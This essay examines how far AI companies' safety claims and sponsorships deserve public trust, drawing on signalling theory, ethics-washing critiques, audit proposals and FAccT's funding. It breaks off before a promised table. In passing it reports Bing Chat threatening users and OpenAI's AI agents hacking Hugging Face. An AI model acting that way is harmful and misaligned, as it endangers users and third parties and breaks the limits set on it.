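# Public trust in AI companies' safety claims, and what company sponsorship does to it

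## What AI companies claim about safety and what makes a claim believable

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, regularly make safety claims, which are public statements about how safe their systems are and how responsibly they run their business. They also sponsor outside bodies, giving money or resources to groups that hold events, do research, test AI models or campaign on AI policy. Outsiders see little of how a company trains and tests a model, so they depend heavily on what the company tells them or pays others to find out. People disagree about whether the claims deserve belief and whether the sponsorship helps or hurts.

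### Kinds of safety claim

The loosest safety claims are statements of principle, in which a company describes the values it means to follow. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Outsiders have no way to check much of the text. For example, it is hard to say what would count as OpenAI failing to "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power". Altman's promise to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change" is firmer, because anyone can compare two versions and look for the explanation.

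AI companies have changed their stated principles. Until early 2025, Google's ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The company then replaced that line with a promise of due diligence, which *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) criticised as leaving an almost meaningless reference to human rights. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

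A voluntary commitment is narrower: a promise about future conduct that no law compels the company to make. Seven companies gave the Biden administration a set of these in July 2023, which Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, described at the time. A newer example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories agreed to four layers of control:

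- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The accord created no new legal duty, and Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies added deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and a month later for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

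AI companies made many such pledges in late 2026. In November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA complained it was too weak. By 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles. A British nonprofit drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

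A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would track three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. Outsiders can hold a company to an if-then rule like this more easily than to a principle, although the company itself usually runs the tests that determine whether the condition is met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, includes safety frameworks among the six domains on which it grades companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

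Companies also publish test results with a model, usually in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, ran to 244 pages. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the model's cybersecurity skills were so strong that Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access only to chosen technology partners. Test results are claims about the present, so in principle another laboratory with access to the model could repeat the tests and get a different answer.

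Executives also offer plain reassurance. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the signing of the White House accord. Basu (2026) recorded the remark in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, along with Altman's statement that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Such remarks reach far more people than a system card but contain much less that anyone could test.

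### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in an AI company is a person's willingness to rely on its word or conduct. Most academic work on trust and AI instead studies whether people will rely on a system's output. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), for example, reviewed 329 papers in *Trust in AI* and used a definition based on people's readiness to accept a system's suggestions and share tasks with it. Someone may let a chatbot plan a holiday and still doubt what its maker says about biological weapons. *Conditional Values* (2026) points out that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies, trust in regulators and trust in scientific experts are not interchangeable.

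Trustworthiness is whether a company deserves to be relied on. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on financial and other audits, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave examples of trust without trustworthiness, and of the reverse. Supposedly shrewd professionals entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud. Meanwhile, some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the disease. An AI company could be in either position. It might test its models carefully but be disbelieved because its industry has a bad reputation, or cut corners but be widely trusted because its product is pleasant to use.

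Opinion polls cannot settle whether a company is safe to rely on. O'Neill cited a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Those figures record attitudes to whole professions and are no evidence of whether a particular doctor or journalist is honest. O'Neill compared treating them as such evidence to the advertiser's argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. In the Holberg Prize's interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill said, "Trustworthiness is more important than trust." On this view, the sensible aim is trust that fits the evidence, which will sometimes mean less trust.

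Getting the evidence is the hard part because, as O'Neill said in a lecture, "the untrustworthy have to try to mask their untrustworthiness". A careless company has good reason to sound like a careful one. The credibility of a claim, meaning how far people believe it given who makes it and what supports it, should therefore depend on whether a careless company could have made the same claim just as easily.

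### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the term as communication that costs nothing, binds nobody and carries no enforceable duty to be truthful. In the classic model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. As *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarizes their result, messages become less informative as the two parties' aims diverge, until they are "babbling" that contains no information.

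If customers and regulators rewarded every company that announced "our model is safe", careless companies would announce it too, since doing so takes no effort. Listeners who noticed that every company made the claim would stop reacting to it.

Cheap talk can still be informative in some conditions. When a company warns customers about a fault that would lose money for both sides, customers have good reason to listen because their interests align with the company's. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that expects to need people's trust next year has a motive to be honest now. That motive weakens if outsiders cannot later check whether a statement was true, as is often the case with the inner workings of an AI company.

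A costly signal is an act that a careless company would find too expensive to copy. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 paper on hiring, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains. An employer who cannot observe ability offers a high wage to applicants with a certain level of education. If that education is sufficiently harder for less able people to obtain, only the able will find it worth the effort, so the employer can use the diploma to identify them even if nobody learned anything useful. A diploma that was equally hard for everyone to obtain would not distinguish between applicants, however hard it was.

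An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is careful. Imagine 100 companies like it, 40 careful and 60 careless. Suppose 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones would sign a safety pledge, but 50% of the careful ones and only 5% of the careless ones would make a sacrifice, such as letting an outside body block a release.

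| What the observer sees | Careful companies | Careless companies | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| It signs the pledge | 95% of 40 = 38 | 90% of 60 = 54 | 38 ÷ (38 + 54) ≈ 41% |
| It declines the pledge | 2 | 6 | 2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25% |
| It takes the costly step | 50% of 40 = 20 | 5% of 60 = 3 | 20 ÷ (20 + 3) ≈ 87% |
| It does not take the costly step | 20 | 57 | 20 ÷ (20 + 57) ≈ 26% |

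Signing the pledge raises the observer's estimate that a company is careful from 40% to about 41%. Taking the costly step raises it to about 87%, even though half of the careful companies never take it. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of careful to careless companies' rates of taking each action: 95 to 90 for the pledge and 50 to 5 for the step. When nearly every company signs a pledge, signing is weak evidence of care. Refusing is stronger evidence of carelessness, provided the company didn't refuse for another reason, such as disliking the wording or the host.

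Nobody has measured these percentages for real AI companies, so observers have to guess them, and much of the disagreement about safety claims comes from their different guesses. Some critics accuse the industry of ethics washing, which means using safety talk to gain reputation without letting it constrain decisions. These critics in effect believe that careless companies would do nearly everything that careful ones do.

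A promise can be a costly signal, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. CSET's researchers distinguish four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands by committing publicly, for instance to testing its models. It can sink costs at the start, for example by investing heavily in testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of its systems. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front and may recover over time, for example by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

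CSET's inclusion of public commitments fits Spence's logic only if companies are penalized for breaking them. A careless company expects to break its word more often, so the penalty weighs more heavily on it. If nobody would notice or mind the breach, there is no penalty and the promise is cheap talk again. The December dates matter for the White House accord because they make a breach easier to notice. Anyone can ask on 1 January which auditor a company has hired, whereas the September text set no deadline.

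It is often hard to tell how much a company's actions cost it. By keeping Claude Mythos Preview off the general market, Anthropic gave up sales that a company interested only in revenue would have wanted. But the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was, and selected partners still got to use it, so the cost is uncertain. OpenAI's delayed share sale may also have cost it less than it appears, since Basu writes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

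Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied signalling theory to AI developers and saw a dilemma. A company can send some signals without changing much of what it does, but more demanding signals may be incompatible with staying competitive. Rosenstock also worried that once companies know an audience rewards a particular signal, they have reason to produce it without the conduct it is supposed to indicate.

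AI may be making rigorous documents weaker evidence of competence. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services such as law and software, observes that such documents used to be evidence of competence because weak providers struggled to produce them. Generative AI removes most of that difficulty. According to the paper, the signals that remain are commitments that cost money when things go wrong, such as indemnities and liability caps. The argument applies only partly to safety documents, since a system card reports experiments that someone has to run, but the card's length is no longer much reason to believe it.

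### What companies sponsor, and who is watching

AI companies sponsor events, research, evaluations and advocacy, and they stand to gain something different from each.

A company that sponsors a conference or public debate on AI safety has its name shown beside those of respected speakers, and its staff meet the officials, journalists and possible recruits who attend. It may also get some say over the programme. Sponsorship costs little for a large AI company, and a careless one can afford it as easily as a careful one.

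Research grants can give an AI company knowledge it needs to make its models safer. The grants also give the company a say in which questions researchers study, and results it can cite as the work of outsiders. Altman's principles include a promise of this sort, to make "significant use" of the OpenAI Foundation's resources to work on new risks with other companies, governments and society.

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside a company that test its models or check its practices, can find faults that the company's own staff missed, and a good verdict from them carries more weight than the company's praise of itself. The six signatories of the White House accord are to hire auditors, whose clients will therefore be the companies they examine. This is a conflict of interest, a stake that could bias someone's judgement whether or not it does. Even where no fee is involved, companies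 have some choice over who examines them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, and said it would give "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Companies have also set up their own bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023. One of its aims, Ee and O'Brien noted, is to enable independent evaluations.

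Advocacy covers campaigns, policy groups and political spending. A company that funds it hopes to get laws it can accept, and to have civic groups make arguments that would sound worse coming from a business. A careful company might fund a campaign for strict rules because they would bind its less careful rivals, while a careless one might pay to keep the rules weak. Both could describe the money as support for responsible AI.

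In all four cases, the terms of the payment are more informative than its size. Researchers who are free to publish whatever they find may publish something that damages the company, so a company with much to hide would be more reluctant to offer a grant on those terms.

The audiences for safety claims differ in what they can check. The public mostly sees headlines and executives' remarks, and has little means of testing either. Paying customers, especially large businesses, can run their own trials, ask for warranties and switch suppliers. Regulators can sometimes demand documents or access to a model, though under a voluntary scheme they have to ask. Investors may hear starker warnings than any of these groups. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported from Reuters. Researchers are best able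 to read a system card critically and repeat its tests, and the companies also offer them grants, conference money and evaluation contracts.

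## Three views on whether the claims deserve belief

People who study AI companies' safety claims tend to take one of three positions. Defenders of voluntary governance think public commitments are worth having even when no law enforces them. Critics who speak of ethics washing think the commitments mainly protect companies' reputations and help them avoid regulation. Advocates of verification think outsiders should believe the claims they can check and suspend judgement about the rest. Some people hold parts of more than one position.

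### The case for public commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework made of if-then rules. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, the company had to bring in stricter safeguards. When Anthropic announced the third version in February 2026, it said it had hoped the policy would be a "forcing function" that made its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped to start a "race to the top" in which rivals would publish similar policies and lawmakers would borrow from them.

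Anthropic thinks much of this worked. To meet its own standard on chemical and biological weapons, it built programs called classifiers that screen users' messages and the model's answers, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers of the most advanced models to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and nobody knows what its rivals would have done without it. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

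Defenders add that companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the seven companies that made commitments to the Biden administration that year intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Three years later, Congress was still at an impasse. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September 2026 accord as another stopgap. It also reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the signing that the accord was "a start". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian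 Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step but says it left questions open.

A public promise also puts a company's reputation at stake, which matters to the company if customers act on what they think of it. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give a formula for how a buyer might value an uncertain investment in AI:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

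Here E(X) is the return the buyer expects on average, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects an AI system to earn it $10 million, with a σ of $12 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 12 = $4 million to the bank. If the supplier convinces the bank that its safeguards work, and σ falls to $6 million, the value rises to $7 million. The supplier can then charge more, so it has a commercial reason to make safety commitments and keep them. If the bank doesn't believe the commitments, σ stays at $12 million and the supplier gains nothing from making them.

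This pressure is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) in the formula covers the buyer's own returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. A bank will pay for protection against errors in its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same model to design a pathogen. The researchers do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

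Few defenders think promises should replace law. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduced risk, partly by making a pause more likely if a company could not put protective measures in place quickly enough. He added that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

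### When a company withdraws its promise

The best reply to the defenders is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to that pause in Version 3.0. According to GovAI, the company had originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and replaces some hard commitments with "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards".

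The company gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in an AI newsletter, replied that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" on which people had relied. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Odysseus was bound to the mast. When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear". One reader, commenting on *Responsible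 Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defending the change, recalled employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the policy.

Karnofsky replied in the post that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also thinks binding rules are a mistake in principle at this stage, because companies know too little to choose them well. Mowshowitz disputes that the warning covered the change Anthropic made. The previous version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but he reads the new version to mean that Anthropic is willing to pass the threshold first.

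Mowshowitz thinks it was more honest to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later, and he says almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argues that a company that breaks its word for good reasons has still broken it, and that people should believe its next promise less.

That seems right, and it means a commitment can be useful even if outsiders have little reason to believe it. The classifiers Anthropic built work the same whether or not outsiders trusted the policy. But people deciding how far to rely on the company's next promise now know that it may revise a rule when keeping it becomes burdensome. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. Publishing the list lets anyone compare the texts, but it is hard to hold a company to a standard that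 changes about once a month.

### The case that it is ethics washing

The phrase "ethics washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of advertising care for the environment without acting on it. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) found only 20 English-language documents in the Web of Science database, as of April 2024, with the newer term in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The earliest definitions they cite date from 2019. That year, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. In December 2019, the journalist Karen Hao called the episode "the most acute example" of ethics washing in AI.

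Critics who use the term think companies treat ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint" (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*). In their view, a company publishes its values on a web page but bases its decisions on product plans, release dates and partnerships. They expect companies to prefer words like "safety", "trust" and "responsibility", which suggest technical procedures, to words like "justice", which lead to arguments about who gains and who loses.

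They also think that, beyond reputation, the companies want to delay regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, businesses cast doubt on the risks and said there was not yet enough evidence to act. Casper and colleagues fear a repeat with AI, because the companies control so much of the evidence. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from the incident.

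On this view, the White House accord looks more like a way to avoid law than a first step towards it. Duball reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" at the signing and still opposes federal legislation. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

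### How to tell a serious ethics office from a symbolic one

Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by behaviour, because an accusation that depends on what executives secretly intend is hard to test. Under their definition, an organisation is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics but does not act in ways that sufficiently match the signal. A company that behaves badly but never signals such a commitment is not ethics washing.

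They concentrate on one common device, the ethics office, and ask whether it has power, meaning that it can get other parts of the company to do things they would not otherwise do. They borrow three conditions from a 1971 theory of power within organisations. The office must cope with an uncertainty that matters to the company, such as how a new system will affect the people who use it. It must be hard to replace. And it must be central, meaning that its work is connected to the work of other units and the company would soon be in trouble if that work stopped. An office that meets all three conditions to some degree has some power and is more than a symbol.

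Google's council probably failed the test of centrality. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that engineers could ignore. When Google dissolved it, product development continued as before. Even wise and sincere members would have made no difference.

Biddle and colleagues turn the theory into questions for a journalist, auditor or regulator to ask. The table gives a selection.

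| What to find out | Questions to ask | What the answers help to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a real ethics office? | Does it set specific requirements for development teams? Can staff report problems to it in confidence? | A symbolic office |
| Does it have power? | Do projects need its approval? Has it ever refused? Do other units obey it? | A symbolic office |
| Can it monitor the company, and can others monitor it? | How do its budget and staff compare with those of the development teams? Who can dismiss its members? Can former employees criticise the company freely? | An office with some power that still fails |

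The last row matters because a company can be ethics washing even when its office has real power. The office may be too small for the company it oversees. It may apply its rules except when a deadline is close. Or executives may have co-opted it, so that it enforces consent forms for research subjects while helping to cover up more serious misconduct.

Companies can decline to answer, but Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to respond when people question it in good faith. If it stays silent or replies with a link to marketing material, people have a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof. This rule is useful to outsiders because they would otherwise learn nothing from a refusal.

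One objection is that the standard is too demanding, since even a powerless office might put up posters that lead an engineer to reconsider a decision. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen. They claim only that the office itself is a performance, not that every company with a weak office is ethics washing.

The same questions apply to the internal teams and board committees that the White House accord requires, and a company's chart of its committees does little to answer them. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If that is accurate, OpenAI employed people who saw a problem but lacked the power to make others deal with it.

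### What OpenAI talks about

Wilfley and colleagues approached the question by studying OpenAI's vocabulary. They collected 424 articles published between December 2015 and July 2025 in the News and Research sections of the company's website, along with 180 research papers and reports that OpenAI staff had written or co-written. They sorted related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. They then used software to group phrases with similar meanings and find themes they had not chosen in advance. Finally, they read the items that used a form of the word "ethics", and the website articles that OpenAI had filed under safety or ethics, to see how the company used these words.

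OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics" on its website. It appeared in 16 of the 424 articles studied (3.8%), and only once in 11 of those. In 2024, the peak year, the researchers counted 7 mentions of ethics, 386 of risk and 687 of safety. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new chief compliance officer, and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word "ethics" in the body.

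OpenAI's research papers were somewhat different, with a form of the word "ethics" appearing in 31 of the 180 (17.2%). Two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners and readers give OpenAI more reason to discuss ethics explicitly. They conclude that the company has absorbed ethics into a narrower, more technical idea of safety, and that this amounts to significant ethics washing.

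The evidence supports the claim about vocabulary better than the claim about ethics washing. Counting words cannot show what OpenAI does, and the researchers leave the comparison with its technical practices to later work. They studied only OpenAI, so readers can't tell whether it is unusual. The charge also fits poorly with Biddle and colleagues' account of ethics washing, which requires a company to advertise its ethics, because OpenAI was barely mentioning ethics. The charge makes more sense if it concerns safety, which OpenAI mentions constantly, but supporting it would require comparing those hundreds of statements about safety with the company's conduct.

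A smaller problem is that word counts can easily mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, far more than in 2019 or 2020, because the word has a technical meaning unrelated to government. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. The researchers caught this by looking at the surrounding phrases.

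### What the charge of ethics washing struggles to explain

The comparison with tobacco is weakest where AI companies talk about danger. Cigarette makers denied that their product was harmful, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside the White House in September that AI has "very real risks". If safety talk were meant simply to prevent regulation, it would also be odd that company frameworks became models for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

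Critics answer both points. Wilfley and colleagues cite Karen Hao's claim, in her 2025 book on OpenAI, that executives' talk of catastrophe draws attention away from nearer problems such as lost jobs. And Anthropic itself says that governments have started to require companies to write and publish frameworks, which the leading companies were already doing. Such a law requires little new of those companies. These suspicions are reasonable, but they come close to making the theory impossible to refute, because if denying a danger and admitting it are both evidence of bad faith, nothing a company says could count in its favour.

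Blanket cynicism also removes one of a company's reasons for taking care. If the public dismisses every safety claim as washing, a careful company gets no more credit than a careless one. Biddle and colleagues avoid this problem by saying in advance what evidence would clear a company. An ethics office that has stopped a profitable project counts in the company's favour, even if the company boasts about it afterwards.

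### The case for believing only what outsiders can check

Advocates of verification think trust and cynicism are both guesses about character, and that outsiders would do better to examine the facts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts regularly check the leading AI companies' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They want this to give "justified confidence" even to people who strongly distrust the companies.

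Brundage and colleagues do not think that publishing more would be enough. A company has good reason to keep some details secret, such as how it protects its models from theft, and many of the other details mean little to a non-expert. They also do not want companies "grading their own homework", which has a poor record in other industries. Financial auditors handle these problems by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues would have AI auditors interview staff, inspect training processes and look at how managers make decisions, because a model that passes its tests can still cause harm if the company protects it badly or misuses it internally. An audit would expire when the system it describes changes.

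They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information that the company supplies. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon move to the second level, which requires more access and less reliance on the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Outsiders who believe only claims that someone has checked are therefore still relying heavily on the company's word.

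Some companies say they want more checking. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Anthropic's revised policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, but the company said in February that its current models did not yet require this.

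Many of the people who argue for audits also have something to gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models. The paper lists these affiliations, and having a stake doesn't make their argument wrong. But a reader who discounts a company's praise of its own safety work should discount this argument a little too.

### When checking becomes theatre

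An audit can also be done for show. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn of a "checkbox exercise" and of companies shopping for favourable auditors. They write that developers now have strong influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it, so outsiders may never learn of a bad result. Anthropic may have had good reasons for keeping its latest model from a British safety institute, but a company that chooses its own examiner invites suspicion. To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes rules and a body that would audit the auditors.

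The usefulness of an audit depends heavily on those rules. If auditors pass careless companies almost as often as careful ones, the public learns as little from a pass as from a signed pledge. The pass might do more harm than the pledge, since people expect an audit to be informative.

A second difficulty is that even perfectly honest auditors can only report what somebody knows how to measure. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. An auditor could usefully confirm that Anthropic had described its uncertainty fairly, but could not say whether the model was safe.

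A test finding also doesn't by itself force a company to act. Mowshowitz points out that many people backed organisations like METR because they believed a worrying result would trigger a pause. He now expects companies to fall back on their own judgement when one arrives. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues similarly about the White House accord that industry self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

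The public also has to decide what to believe while nobody can check the companies' claims. If people treat an unproven danger as no danger, the companies benefit from every gap in the evidence. Casper and colleagues describe this trap and propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence. Under Biddle and colleagues' rule about silence, outsiders have grounds to lower their confidence when a company advertises its safety but refuses reasonable requests to show its work, even before anyone has proved anything. This makes verification a more workable position because it puts the burden on the company, which holds the information.

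### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some is about values, such as how much risk to tolerate while companies and governments learn.

One question is whether AI companies keep their promises. The case for relying on commitments requires that companies mostly keep them, or at least suffer when they don't. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review that found the leading companies had backed away from some safety protocols. If they dropped only a few and kept many, that would weaken the case less than a general retreat would.

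Another question is whether the public, customers and regulators can tell good claims from bad. The case for putting reputation at stake holds only if they can, at least roughly. If people believe whichever company sounds most confident, careless companies lose nothing by making promises, and audits will change little unless their results reach people in a form they can use.

The last question is whether a sponsor's money corrupts the people who take it or only makes them look corrupt. Casper and colleagues reproduce an earlier finding that a large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. The companies also pay for conferences and evaluations. Verification depends on these experts, who are compromised if the money changes what they find and say. If it affects only how they look, their findings may be sound, but the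 public can't easily tell.

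## The case for and against sponsored ethics and safety events

Technology companies sponsor many of the conferences where researchers criticise them. Defenders say the money lets students and campaigners attend, while opponents say it gives a company a good reputation among the people best placed to judge it. One of the best-documented cases is the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an annual research meeting on how automated systems treat people. FAccT's leaders have twice turned down Google as a sponsor, and commissioned a review that shows how much the conference depends on company sponsorship.

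### Why FAccT turned Google away

FAccT began in 2018 and has always sought money from large technology companies and charitable foundations. It suspended Google as a sponsor in early 2021, after the company parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Gebru had co-founded FAccT and Mitchell was co-chairing its programme that year, so the organisers were judging a company in dispute with two of their colleagues.

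Gebru said Google fired her because she would not retract a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google said she had resigned and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". The company accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct and copying confidential documents. Times Higher Education reported both sides and called FAccT's decision the first tentative sign of an academic backlash. The conference accepted Gebru's paper at about the same time.

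Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told VentureBeat that having Google as a sponsor "would not be in the best interests of the community". He did not say which account of the departures the organisers believed. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, remained a sponsor.

In 2022 FAccT's steering committee voted on possible sponsors and rejected two, Google and Meta. DeepMind, Google's sister company, gave $75,000 that year, as much as any other sponsor. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, worried that the committee might reject only companies that had recently been in the news, even when other sponsors had much in common with them. DeepMind's sponsorship suggests they were right. A company could stay on good terms with FAccT by avoiding scandal, even if it behaved no better than Google.

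### What the sponsors paid for

FAccT's income in 2022 was $775,000. Sponsors gave $365,000 of it, attendees paid $187,000 in registration fees, and the ACM added a one-time gift of $223,000. Companies provided 71% of the sponsorship. DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon gave $75,000 each, Naver, LG and Twitter gave $10,000 each, and Microsoft gave $5,000. The rest came from three foundations. Luminate gave $75,000, and Sloan and MacArthur gave $30,000 between them.

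Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs of the conference at $386,500, about twice what registration fees raised. That figure may be too high, because the five items they call essential (the venue, streaming, the online platform, event management and a fee to the ACM) add up to $336,500. The $50,000 difference is exactly what FAccT spent on invited speakers, whose fees they count as inessential elsewhere in the review. Registration fees would not have covered the essential costs on either figure.

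The table uses the higher figure and supposes that the same number of people would have come and paid the same fees.

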